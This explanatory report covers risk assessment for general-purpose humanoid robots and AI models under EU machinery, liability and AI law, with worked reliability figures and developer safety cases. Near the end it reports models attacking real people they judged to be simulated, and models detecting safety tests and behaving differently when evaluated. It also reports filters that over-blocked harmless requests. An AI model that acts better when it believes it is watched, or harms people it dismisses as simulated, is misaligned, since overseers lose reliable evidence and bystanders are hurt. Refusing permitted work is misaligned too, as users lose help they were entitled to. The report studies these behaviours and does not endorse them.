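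Even a very good learned monitor would have trouble qualifying for a performance level. If a robot receives one dangerous command per 100 hours of operation, its monitor can miss at most one in 10,000 such commands to reach level d. SafeGate missed none of the 100 unsafe commands in its test, but that result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%, which is 300 times the limit. A larger test with a newer model could narrow this gap, but only for commands like those in the test.

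The Siemens researchers conclude that a learned monitor of the robot's balance can reduce risk but cannot by itself supply the failure data that a performance level requires. The same reasoning applies to a learned monitor of the robot's tasks. For now, the assessor should treat learned monitors as an extra layer and ask what would happen if they failed. A monitor may be enough if its failure would only cause a bruise, but if the robot could spill hot oil on a child, the maker should use some other means to keep the robot from handling hot oil or to keep children out of the room.

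### Why instructions are the weakest measure

Instructions tell people about a danger without reducing it, and toddlers and most visitors will never read the manual. If a robot works for two hours a day and a family keeps its toddler out of the room 99% of that time, as instructed, the toddler will still spend about seven hours a year in the room with the robot.

A human-like robot may make people less careful. Prather and Keller's study group collected 50 responses to a survey about how people interact with humanoids. The most common view was that a humanoid's appearance leads people to overestimate what it can do. Someone who thinks the robot is watching out for them may stand too close or skip a safety procedure. Training and signs can help, but the robot's appearance and movement keep reinforcing the wrong impression.

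A general-purpose robot depends on instructions more than most machines do, because its maker can design out or guard against only the dangers it knows about and has to leave the rest to the manual. The manual also defines the operating domain, so if users don't follow it, the assumptions behind the other protective measures may be wrong too.

For industrial robots, ISO has responded by asking for more detail in the instruction handbook. Hartmann and colleagues count 23 subsections on the handbook in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, up from 10 in the 2011 edition. Where a robot may touch people, the handbook must state effective masses, contact areas and force limits. These figures are useful to an integrator designing a work cell, but not to a parent.

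The humanoid's maker should instead look through the manual for rules that the robot can enforce. The robot can weigh what it lifts, so the 10 kg limit belongs in its controls. It can also measure the slope of the floor, so the controls can keep it from walking on sloped floors. The manual can then focus on what only people can do, such as lifting a fallen robot off somebody.

### Two packages for the example robot

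The maker could combine these measures in two ways. The first is to separate the robot from people with a fence, whose gate stays locked until the robot has sat down in a dock and switched off its motors. The robot can't fall over while seated, so cutting its power is as safe as it is for the box-stacking arm.

The other set of measures lets people share the room with the robot. The robot has a padded shell and moves at no more than 0.17 m/s when anyone is near. If somebody comes closer than the robot's height, it stands still or crouches. A system like SafeGate checks each command, and the manual describes the remaining risks.

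| Danger | Separation | Shared room |
|---|---|---|
| The robot falls on somebody | Prevented unless the fence or lock fails | Less likely and less severe, but no proven performance level |
| The robot walks into somebody's head | Prevented unless the fence or lock fails | Below the pain limit for adults, if the robot detects them |
| The robot cuts or burns somebody | Prevented unless the fence or lock fails | Depends on learned software |
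| The robot leaves something dangerous behind | Not covered | The command check may catch it |
| An owner invents a new task | Same protection, if nobody has to be inside | Depends on whether the software recognises the danger |

The separation package is much stronger, and engineers already know how to assess nearly all the equipment in it. It suits a stockroom, where the robot can move cartons all night with nobody inside the fence, but it cannot be used for tasks such as handing somebody a cup of tea.

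The shared-room package is closer to what families want, but it can't yet meet the level d or e worked out earlier for people within falling range. More padding or command checking wouldn't change that, because the balance system has no established level.

The maker could solve much of that problem by mounting the same arms and hands on a wide, heavy wheeled base. The robot would then stay upright without power, so an ordinary emergency stop would work. It could no longer climb stairs, but the operating domain suggested for it already excludes them.

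## Reassessing when the robot is updated, retrained or moved

A humanoid robot's original risk assessment can become wrong when the maker sends new software overnight, an owner teaches the robot a chore, or a firm moves it to another building, even though the robot looks the same. Most changes to a humanoid are like these. They are harder to notice than a new wheeled base in place of legs, which would clearly require the maker to reassess robots it had already sold.

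Under EU machinery law, the need for a new assessment depends largely on whether the maker foresaw the change when it sold the robot.

### Foreseen changes and substantial modifications

Under recital 32 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the original risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates. Recitals explain a law but are not binding by themselves, so the duty to assess ordinary updates in advance has a weaker legal basis than a related, binding duty in Annex III. Under that annex, the maker must assess hazards that it can foresee from the intended evolution of a machine's "self-evolving behaviour".

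An unforeseen change may be a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(16), it must meet four conditions:

1. Somebody changes the machine, by physical or digital means, after it has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. As a result, the machine needs guards or protective devices that involve altering its safety control system, or it needs extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

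Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. Article 18 exempts non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use.

Recital 26 describes the fourth condition more broadly, as a need for "new significant protective measures". Suppose an unforeseen update lets the example humanoid use cleaning products, and the right protection is a software rule against mixing bleach with ammonia. That rule is a significant protective measure, so the change meets the condition as the recital words it. It meets the article's version only if a software rule counts as a "protective device", which Annex III defines as a device, other than a physical barrier, that reduces risk. Software can be a safety component under Recital 19, which supports that reading but does not settle it. Where the two texts conflict, a court would normally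 follow the article.

For a robot that has to balance, the condition about stability may cover more changes than the drafters intended. If the example humanoid learns to hold a 10 kg carton at a height of 1.6 m, the combined centre of mass rises from about 0.82 m to 0.92 m, and a fall releases about 680 J instead of 530 J. If the maker did not foresee this change and the robot needs a new balance measure to hold the carton safely, the change is substantial.

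The definition is still an improvement. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* says the old Directive gave little guidance, so manufacturers, integrators and safety experts had to judge which changes called for a new CE marking. Official help with the new definition has been slow. The industrial supplier item recommends that firms keep using aids written for the old Directive, such as the German labour ministry's interpretation paper. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters of the official guide on 5 November 2026. None of them covers substantial modification, although one of the drafting groups is responsible for it.

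### Four events in the life of the example robot

| Event | Is a new assessment due? | Who has to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker sends a new skill over the air | Yes, unless the original assessment already covers the skill | The maker |
| The owner teaches the robot a skill | Only if the change is substantial, which it can't be if the maker foresaw it | A business that owns the robot; nobody in a household |
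| A firm moves the robot from a warehouse to a shop | Probably not under the Machinery Regulation, but usually under workplace safety law | The employer |
| The maker replaces the AI model | Yes, for every skill that depends on the model | The maker, possibly with a notified body |

The answers for the new skill and the new model rest partly on good practice, because the Regulation leaves a gap. A maker could announce at the time of sale that its robot will keep gaining abilities, as 1X does for NEO, and then argue that it foresaw every later skill, so no update is a substantial modification. But the maker would also have had to assess all those skills before selling the robot, which it could not do without knowing what they were. The sensible reading is that a maker has foreseen a skill only if it knew enough to assess it, but Article 3(16) does not say this.

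In practice, the gap is smaller than it looks. The safety requirements apply to each robot when the maker places it on the market, and Article 10 requires manufacturers to take account of design changes during series production. Once the maker ships new robots with the new skill, the risk assessment for those robots has to cover that skill. It would be strange to ignore the result for robots of the same model that received the same software at home.

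Responsibility is harder to assign when a skill comes from another company. If a shop owner downloads a shelf-stacking skill from an independent developer, Article 18 puts the duties on the person who "carries out" the modification. This could be the developer, who knows what the software does, or the owner, who chose to install it on this robot. A robot maker that runs the app store can avoid this dispute by assessing each skill itself before offering it.

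The maker designed the robot to learn new skills from its owner, so the maker has to assess the teaching function before sale. Annex III also requires the maker to set limits for the robot's safety functions and to prevent operators, or the robot's own learning, from changing settings in a way that could create a hazardous situation. An owner may therefore teach the humanoid a new way to carry a tray, but the lesson must not raise the robot's speed limit near people.

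These limits do little about semantic hazards. A parent could teach the robot to put dishwasher tablets in a low cupboard without changing a single safety setting. Even if a taught skill counted as a substantial modification, the household exemption would free the parent from the manufacturer's duties. It would not cover a shop owner who taught the same skill for the business. *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a brochure from the Dutch technology industry association FME, also excludes consumers' do-it-yourself changes from its scope but recommends the same good practice for them.

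The exemption applies only to the owner's own use. If the parent shares the skill with a thousand other households, the exemption no longer clearly covers the parent. If the maker distributes the skill, the skill becomes the maker's update.

**A move from the warehouse to the shop.** Of the four events, moving the robot can raise the risk the most, although it changes the robot the least. In the assessment above, the required performance level rises from c behind a fence to e among customers, which lowers the maximum permitted rate of dangerous failures by a factor of 30. But moving the robot does not change it "by physical or digital means", so the move alone cannot be a substantial modification.

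The European Parliament considered a definition of substantial modification that came closer to covering a robot moved to a new workplace. Parltrack's *1 Amendments of Geoffroy DIDIER related to 2021/0105(COD)* reproduces the proposal, which defined the term as a change in a machine's "specific application". The adopted text does not include this. The proposal also kept the words "by physical or digital means", so it might have covered a robot that received new software to work in a shop, but not one that was moved there unchanged.

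The answer changes if the assessed machine included the fence. Taking the robot out of its fenced cell then removes a guard, which is a physical change. If the shop needs laser scanners wired into the safety controls to replace the fence, the move probably meets all four conditions, provided the original manufacturer did not plan for it. The firm that moved the robot would then legally become its manufacturer.

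Workplace law covers some of the remaining cases. When safety depends on how work equipment is installed, a 2009 EU directive requires a competent person to inspect it after assembly at a new site. It is unclear whether a humanoid that walks to a new site has been "installed" there. The directive also protects workers rather than customers, who are most of the people in a shop. The maker should therefore treat a move as foreseeable when it first assesses the robot, even if the manual forbids moving it.

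Adding a skill leaves a robot's existing skills largely unchanged, but replacing its AI planning model can change how it performs all of them. If the robot has 20 skills, adding one creates 40 new ordered pairs of skills to test. If the model is then replaced, all 420 pairs may have changed and need testing. Bounding each pair's failure rate at 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, so the new skill requires 12,000 trials and the new model 126,000.

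Updates also limit the evidence that a maker can collect from robots in use. A fleet of 1,000 humanoids that each run for 2,000 hours a year collects 2 million hours annually. It would need 18 months without a fall to show that the robots fall less than once per million hours. If the maker replaces the balance software every three months, each version collects only 500,000 hours. Even if a version has no falls in that time, the upper bound on its fall rate is six per million hours, twice the most that level c allows. The maker could carry some evidence over to a new version, but a clean record would not be enough to justify this. It would have to show that the new version behaves like the old one in the situations that matter. It could also keep the balance software unchanged while it updates the planner.

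A model that runs on another company's servers may change without the robot's maker doing anything. The Regulation requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, but a remote model is not installed on the robot. The maker should insist on a fixed version in its contract and test each replacement before the robots use it.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

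Replacing the model may also require a notified body's involvement if the model ensures a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The Regulation does not define this phrase, so it is unclear whether it covers models that learn during training and then run with fixed parameters, as most AI models do.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that they do. In its view, the Regulation is concerned with what a system can do as a result of learning, whenever the learning took place. A frozen neural network responds to patterns that nobody programmed, and it can be as hard to predict as one that is still learning. Recital 54 partly supports this argument, because it justifies outside assessment by citing dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, all of which a frozen model can have.

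The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" supports the opposite reading, since a frozen model does not change itself. Annex III likewise refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the "intended evolution" of its behaviour after sale. Both sides can cite Recital 55, which excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network fits the first half of that description but hardly the second, because its behaviour comes from training rather than programming.

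Intertek names no authority that has adopted its reading, and it sells AI assurance services, so it would gain from a broad definition. The notified bodies have not settled the question either. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, specifies only that the outside assessment covers the embedded self-evolving system, not the whole machine. IBF Solutions reports that in October the editors of the Commission's guide had not fully approved their draft on AI safety functions.

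Freezing the example humanoid's parameters would not stop its behaviour from changing. With the same model, it could still store notes about the household, or keep an owner's demonstration in memory and imitate it later. The maker could also collect recordings from every home, retrain the model each month and send it back to the robots. Each version would be frozen, but the fleet would keep learning. A better test would be whether the robot's behaviour can change after the assessment without anyone checking the change, but the Regulation does not use it.

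On the broad reading, a notified body has to examine a frozen vision model that stops the robot near people. A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, but the maker would have to return to the notified body sooner if a new model could affect compliance. On the narrow reading, many makers could assess the same model themselves.

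Annex III forbids the control system of a self-evolving machine to make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A humanoid with no defined task cannot comply literally. The maker's best answer is to present the operating domain as the definition, with limits on objects and people as well as places. Until the guide settles whether frozen models count as self-evolving, a cautious maker should assume that they do whenever they perform a safety function.

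### What the accident records show

All of this assumes that someone notices when a change calls for a new assessment. Collaborative robot arms would be a good test, because factories have used them for years and can give them new jobs fairly easily. But no published study appears to have measured how often users redo the risk assessment when they give an arm a new job. A researcher could find out by visiting a sample of factories and comparing each robot's current tool, program and workpiece with those in its last assessment. Without such figures, a humanoid's maker has no good basis for assuming that owners will reassess their robots.

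There are also few documented injuries from humanoids. In one of the clearest cases, a Unitree G1 kicked an engineer during a test, not in routine use. But there are still few humanoids, and no one has to report near misses.

Official statistics would probably miss many accidents in homes. CSIL, a contractor analysing accidents with high-risk machinery for the European Commission, reported in April 2026 that national data were inconsistent and lacked detail. The data come mainly from workplaces. The Commission tried to add other accidents from the European Injury Database, but its data structure was incompatible. Members of the Commission's expert group also want to know whether the machine was at fault in each accident, which cannot be determined from a count of injuries.

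Member states must send accident data every five years, and the next deadline is in July 2030. They must report on the categories listed in the Regulation's Annex I, and on an unlisted category only if its absence from the list concerns them. Humanoids are not listed, so a government that isn't already concerned about them doesn't have to collect the data that might show a reason for concern.

Some of the missing information will be stored on the robots. Annex III requires a log of interventions and of new safety software versions, available for five years after each upload. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the maker must keep that data for one year. The dispute about frozen models therefore affects whether some of these records will exist. Authorities can request the records to check compliance, but the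 Regulation creates no shared database for researchers.

A useful record would include the software version, the task, the place, who was nearby and whether the robot was inside its operating domain. It would also include the hours that robots ran without incident. Two injuries in 10,000 hours is a thousand times the rate of two in 10 million hours, but a reader of press reports could not tell which had occurred.

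### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, making serious allegations about its safety work. Figure AI is a US company developing general-purpose humanoids for workplaces and homes.

Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. He also accuses the company of dismissing several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that he had warned that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot cutting a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

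Figure said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and it called the allegations false in a statement to CNBC, which KMJournal also covered. Those reports date from the week of the filing, when no court had tested either account, and don't cover later developments in the case.

The claim about skulls is physically plausible, but that does not show that Figure ignored the danger or fired Gruendel for pointing it out. If the case reaches trial, the company's internal test records could be more informative than either side's statements, because they might show which forces it measured and what it changed afterwards.

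### Liability after an accident

An injured person can also seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market or into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Baker McKenzie notes that machinery placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the old Machinery Directive. A humanoid first sold in late December 2026 will therefore come under the new liability rules but the old safety rules.

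The Directive counts software as a product and makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use". According to the recitals, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine user's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. The recitals also state that warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, so a manufacturer whose manual bans children from the room could still be liable if its robot falls on a toddler.

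The court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning or to acquire new features after sale. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This approach suits skills taught by the owner better than the Machinery Regulation does. The parent who taught the robot where to put the dishwasher tablets has no duty to assess that skill, but the manufacturer may have to explain why its robot would learn to leave something poisonous within a child's reach.

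Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update under their control. A manufacturer that can update its robots over the air can therefore still be liable for such defects years after the sale.

If someone else substantially modifies the robot outside the maker's control and then puts it back into service or on the market, that person can be liable as a manufacturer. The Directive takes its threshold for a substantial modification from product safety law where one exists, so the narrow test in Article 3(16) applies again to a humanoid that counts as machinery. Under that test, the move to a shop would usually not be a substantial modification, so the injured customer's case against the maker would depend on whether the move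 was a foreseeable use.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the maker refuses. The robot's records may be the best evidence of what happened, but the Machinery Regulation requires the maker to keep data on safety decisions for only one year, and only to show compliance to the authorities. The injured person has three years to bring a claim, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible, so the maker may have lawfully deleted the data before the claim is brought.

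## Assessing a general-purpose AI model whose uses cannot be listed

EU law on artificial intelligence also starts from a stated use, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model has as much trouble stating one as the maker of a humanoid, because users can ask the model for anything they can type. Developers therefore test what a model can do, focus on the few abilities that could help cause a disaster, and leave many other risks to the firms that build products with the model.

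### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act rates the risk of most AI systems by their "intended purpose". Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk and software that sorts holiday photos is not, even if the same model runs both. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". Advertising therefore helps define an AI system's intended purpose by law, whereas for machinery it does so only under non-binding guidance. Reasonably foreseeable misuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

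The concept of intended purpose comes from product safety law. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) calls it an awkward fit for products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which "lack a singular aim". White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticizes the definition of foreseeable misuse for not explaining whose intention counts. The Act partly answers this by defining intended purpose as the use the provider intends. But a bank's chatbot may have one provider for the model and another for the finished product, and only the second knows that the product is for a bank.

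### Rules for the model itself

The Act addresses this problem by regulating the model separately from the products built on it. According to the European Commission, whether a model counts as general-purpose depends on how general it is and how many different tasks it can do well, regardless of how its provider puts it on the market. A model falls into this category because it has no specific application, which is also why a humanoid robot is hard to classify under machinery law.

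All providers of such models have duties under Article 53 of the Act. Article 55 adds more for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to areas such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a test that can be applied without knowing how the model will be used.

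| Who | Main duties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | Document the model, inform the firms that build on it and follow copyright law | The developer of a model that writes text and code |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | The developer of one of the most capable models |
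| Firm that builds a high-risk system on a model | Manage the risks of that system in its intended purpose | A company that sells software for screening job applicants |
| Firm that turns a general product to a high-risk use | The same duties, because it becomes the system's provider | An employer that screens applicants with a general assistant |

The last row may surprise some employers. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, but somebody in a company does so anyway. The company would then have changed the product's intended purpose and might have become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". They also give the original provider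 a reason to forbid high-risk uses in its terms, much as a machine's maker can narrow the intended use by adding a sentence to the manual.

A firm can also become a provider by retraining somebody else's model. The indicative threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines is retraining that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 August 2025 as the starting date for the duties on models. The duties for stand-alone high-risk uses such as recruitment were due a year later, but the Omnibus that changed the rules for machinery postponed them to 2 December 2027. For the 28 months between these dates, EU law requires developers to assess the disasters their models might contribute to, but does not yet impose the corresponding duties for many risky uses.

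### From scenarios to tests

Providers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD, explains that the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers whose models carry systemic risk.

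That chapter lists severe risks instead of uses. Providers must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; large-scale harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* describes a structured process that providers must also follow to identify other systemic risks, so the four are a minimum.

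For each risk, the provider writes scenarios and works out how they might unfold after release. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the provider should use this analysis to design tests, then use the test results and later monitoring to help estimate each risk's probability and severity. A useful scenario identifies who wants to cause the harm, what they lack, and whether the model could supply it. One scenario can represent thousands of differently worded requests, so the provider does not have to predict the exact wording of any of them.

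For example, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, assesses risks from biological and chemical weapons under its own Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate framework for complying with laws and the EU Code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, gives the results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model.

Anthropic uses two main scenarios. In the first, the model helps someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In the second, it helps a group develop a new one. The company considers rare expert talent the limiting factor in the second scenario, so testers assess whether the model could replace that talent.

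Developers assess general-purpose models with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do without assuming a particular use. Some are automated and others involve people working with the model. To measure underlying ability, testers need a version that will not refuse, because a refusal would hide that ability. Anthropic therefore chooses between Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, and Fable, which has the safeguards that ordinary users encounter, depending on what a test is meant to measure. It also trains a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

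Passing such a test proves that the model has the ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because someone with better tools, more time or better prompts might have got the model to pass.

The next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from its system card. Participants worked with the model on two scenarios, one about rare earths and one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Fourteen of the 16 participants in the rare earths scenario, and 13 of the 16 in the bacteriophage scenario, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model misjudged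 how new its ideas were.

The time saved is impressive, but the participants' belief that they needed the model is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without it. The groups were also small. Even if all 32 people had failed independently, the upper limit on the success rate under the 3/n rule would be about 9%.

### Comparing the results with preset tiers

The Code requires providers to set risk tiers in advance and compare each model with them. CSET notes that the tiers must be measurable. Setting them early should make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that a dangerous score is acceptable.

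Anthropic's two tiers for these weapons match its scenarios. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with basic training to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to make a new one. All three of the company's top models since June have reached CB-1, and Anthropic judges that none has reached CB-2.

| Model and month in 2026 | How clear the judgement on CB-2 was |
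|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic held the judgement "with some uncertainty" |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but could not tell what result would have changed it |

A tier works best when everyone can see whether a model has reached it. "Functionally replacing" an expert is a matter of degree, and Mowshowitz complains that such judgements are based on "vibes", though usually good ones. He disputes Anthropic's decision on a different threshold, the one for AI that speeds up AI research, so the agreement on biology is not automatic.

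Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its changes. A company may have good reason to revise a threshold as it learns more about the risk, but each revision makes it harder to compare models over time and weakens the protection that comes from fixing the threshold before seeing the results.

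A test may be too flawed to show how much risk a model poses. When Anthropic measured how well Mythos 5.1 could run a manipulation campaign, the helpful-only version scored within the range of the company's second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test was apparently too easy to separate strong models and because its targets were simulated people. These objections are reasonable, but they leave the company without an answer on one of the Code's four risks.

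### Safeguards and the decision to release

A model that reaches a tier can still go on sale if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Anthropic's safeguards are mostly filters that detect dangerous requests and restrictions on who can use the model without them. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, with filters for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser filters, for organisations and people Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models.

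Filters inevitably stop some harmless requests. When Fable 5 came out in June, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests on blocked topics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledges that the company tuned the filters conservatively. Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The filters still covered work that could be used for good or harm, such as virology and toxicology.

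False alarms are hard to avoid when very few users are dangerous. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology, ten of them mean harm, and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the others. The filter will block about 10,000 harmless people to stop at most ten dangerous ones. Cutting the blocks by 85% would spare about 8,500 harmless people, but it would be a mistake if the filter no longer caught the ten. The developer can't tell whether it still catches them from the number of blocks alone.

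The provider then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Code, it must be able to justify this decision, and Kennedys says it must also notify the EU's AI Office of its framework. Anthropic uses outside testers' findings in its decisions, but it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. The company that wants to sell the model therefore also writes the tiers, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

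The assessment continues after release. Kennedys describes lighter evaluations at trigger points during the model's life, and a full review of the framework at least every 12 months or whenever the provider has reason to doubt it. New models come out more often than once a year, so most of the assessment has to take place at each release. Anthropic, for example, released three generations of Fable and Mythos between 9 June and 9 November 2026.

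### The everyday harms that remain

The procedure covers disasters but leaves out most of the everyday harms a model might cause. A pharmacy's chatbot may give a patient the wrong dose, or a recruitment tool may rank equally good applicants differently because of their names. Neither is likely to qualify as a systemic risk, and the Code's safety chapter applies to models, not to the systems that other firms build with them.

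Developers test for some everyday harms. Anthropic's September card covers child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, political bias and elections. In these tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but when a user made a single harmful request, it gave an undesirable response somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

The model did better in Anthropic's own chat application, where the system prompt, standing instructions that the user doesn't see, includes advice on safety. A company that builds on the model, such as a pharmacy's software supplier, writes its own system prompt, connects its own database and chooses its own users, so it can't predict from either result how its chatbot will behave. The supplier has to test the finished product, but it can at least test it for a known use, serving pharmacy customers.

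This division is less clear for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, because the developer of the model often sells the agent too. The European Commission considers that the Act's existing definitions cover agents, so both the rules for models and the rules for systems apply. But a general-purpose agent still has no single intended purpose, and the model's provider can't pass the assessment on if there is no downstream firm.

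### What people do with the models

Once a model is on sale, its developer can find out what people use it for. In 2024, Anthropic researchers described Clio, a system for doing this. AI models summarise each conversation, group similar summaries and name the groups, so that staff can see what people use Claude for without reading private conversations. In a sample of a million conversations, the largest group, about a tenth of the total, was about web and mobile app development. Smaller groups were about dream interpretation and the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. Some of the company's filters had mistaken the game's combat statistics for a sign of harm. It would have been hard to predict this error from a list of expected uses.

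OpenAI published a similar study with academic economists in September 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, but users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so this came to more than 300 million messages each week.

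A developer can use such figures to make its everyday tests resemble actual use and to add tests for uses it had overlooked. The figures are much less helpful for assessing the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon, because a few malicious users among hundreds of millions may not form a group large enough to notice. Sorting conversations by topic also does not reveal what happened afterwards. A question about the safe dose of a medicine looks the same whether the user is a nursing student or is about to take too much. Both studies predate the current models, which often work on their own for hours, so the proportions have probably changed.

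### How well tests predict use

Current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. More than a hundred experts prepared the report, with support from over 30 countries and international organisations. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article published by the OECD, summarises this conclusion.

Anthropic revised both a safeguard and a risk assessment over the course of its Fable and Mythos releases. It had to loosen Fable 5's biology filters within two months because they raised many more false alarms than it wanted. In its September card, it also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because it had become less certain after reports of how models behaved during cybersecurity tests that went wrong.

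In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 was being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, when it tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

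The researchers recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sensible because a model that dismisses real people as simulated during a test might do the same in ordinary use.

### Models that suspect a test

A model might behave better during a test than in use. According to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, carried by AAP, some models can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. OpenAI has observed something similar in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Models can recognise a test from inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools.

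Before release, AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 96% of test runs as tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 0.04% of runs. That would understate the true rate by a factor of 25, and adding more runs would not correct the error.

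The real distortion is probably smaller, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. Anthropic has tried to measure how often suspicion of a test affects behaviour, using an automated investigator to examine signs of the model's internal state and a judge to score whether the suspicion had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such an effect in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

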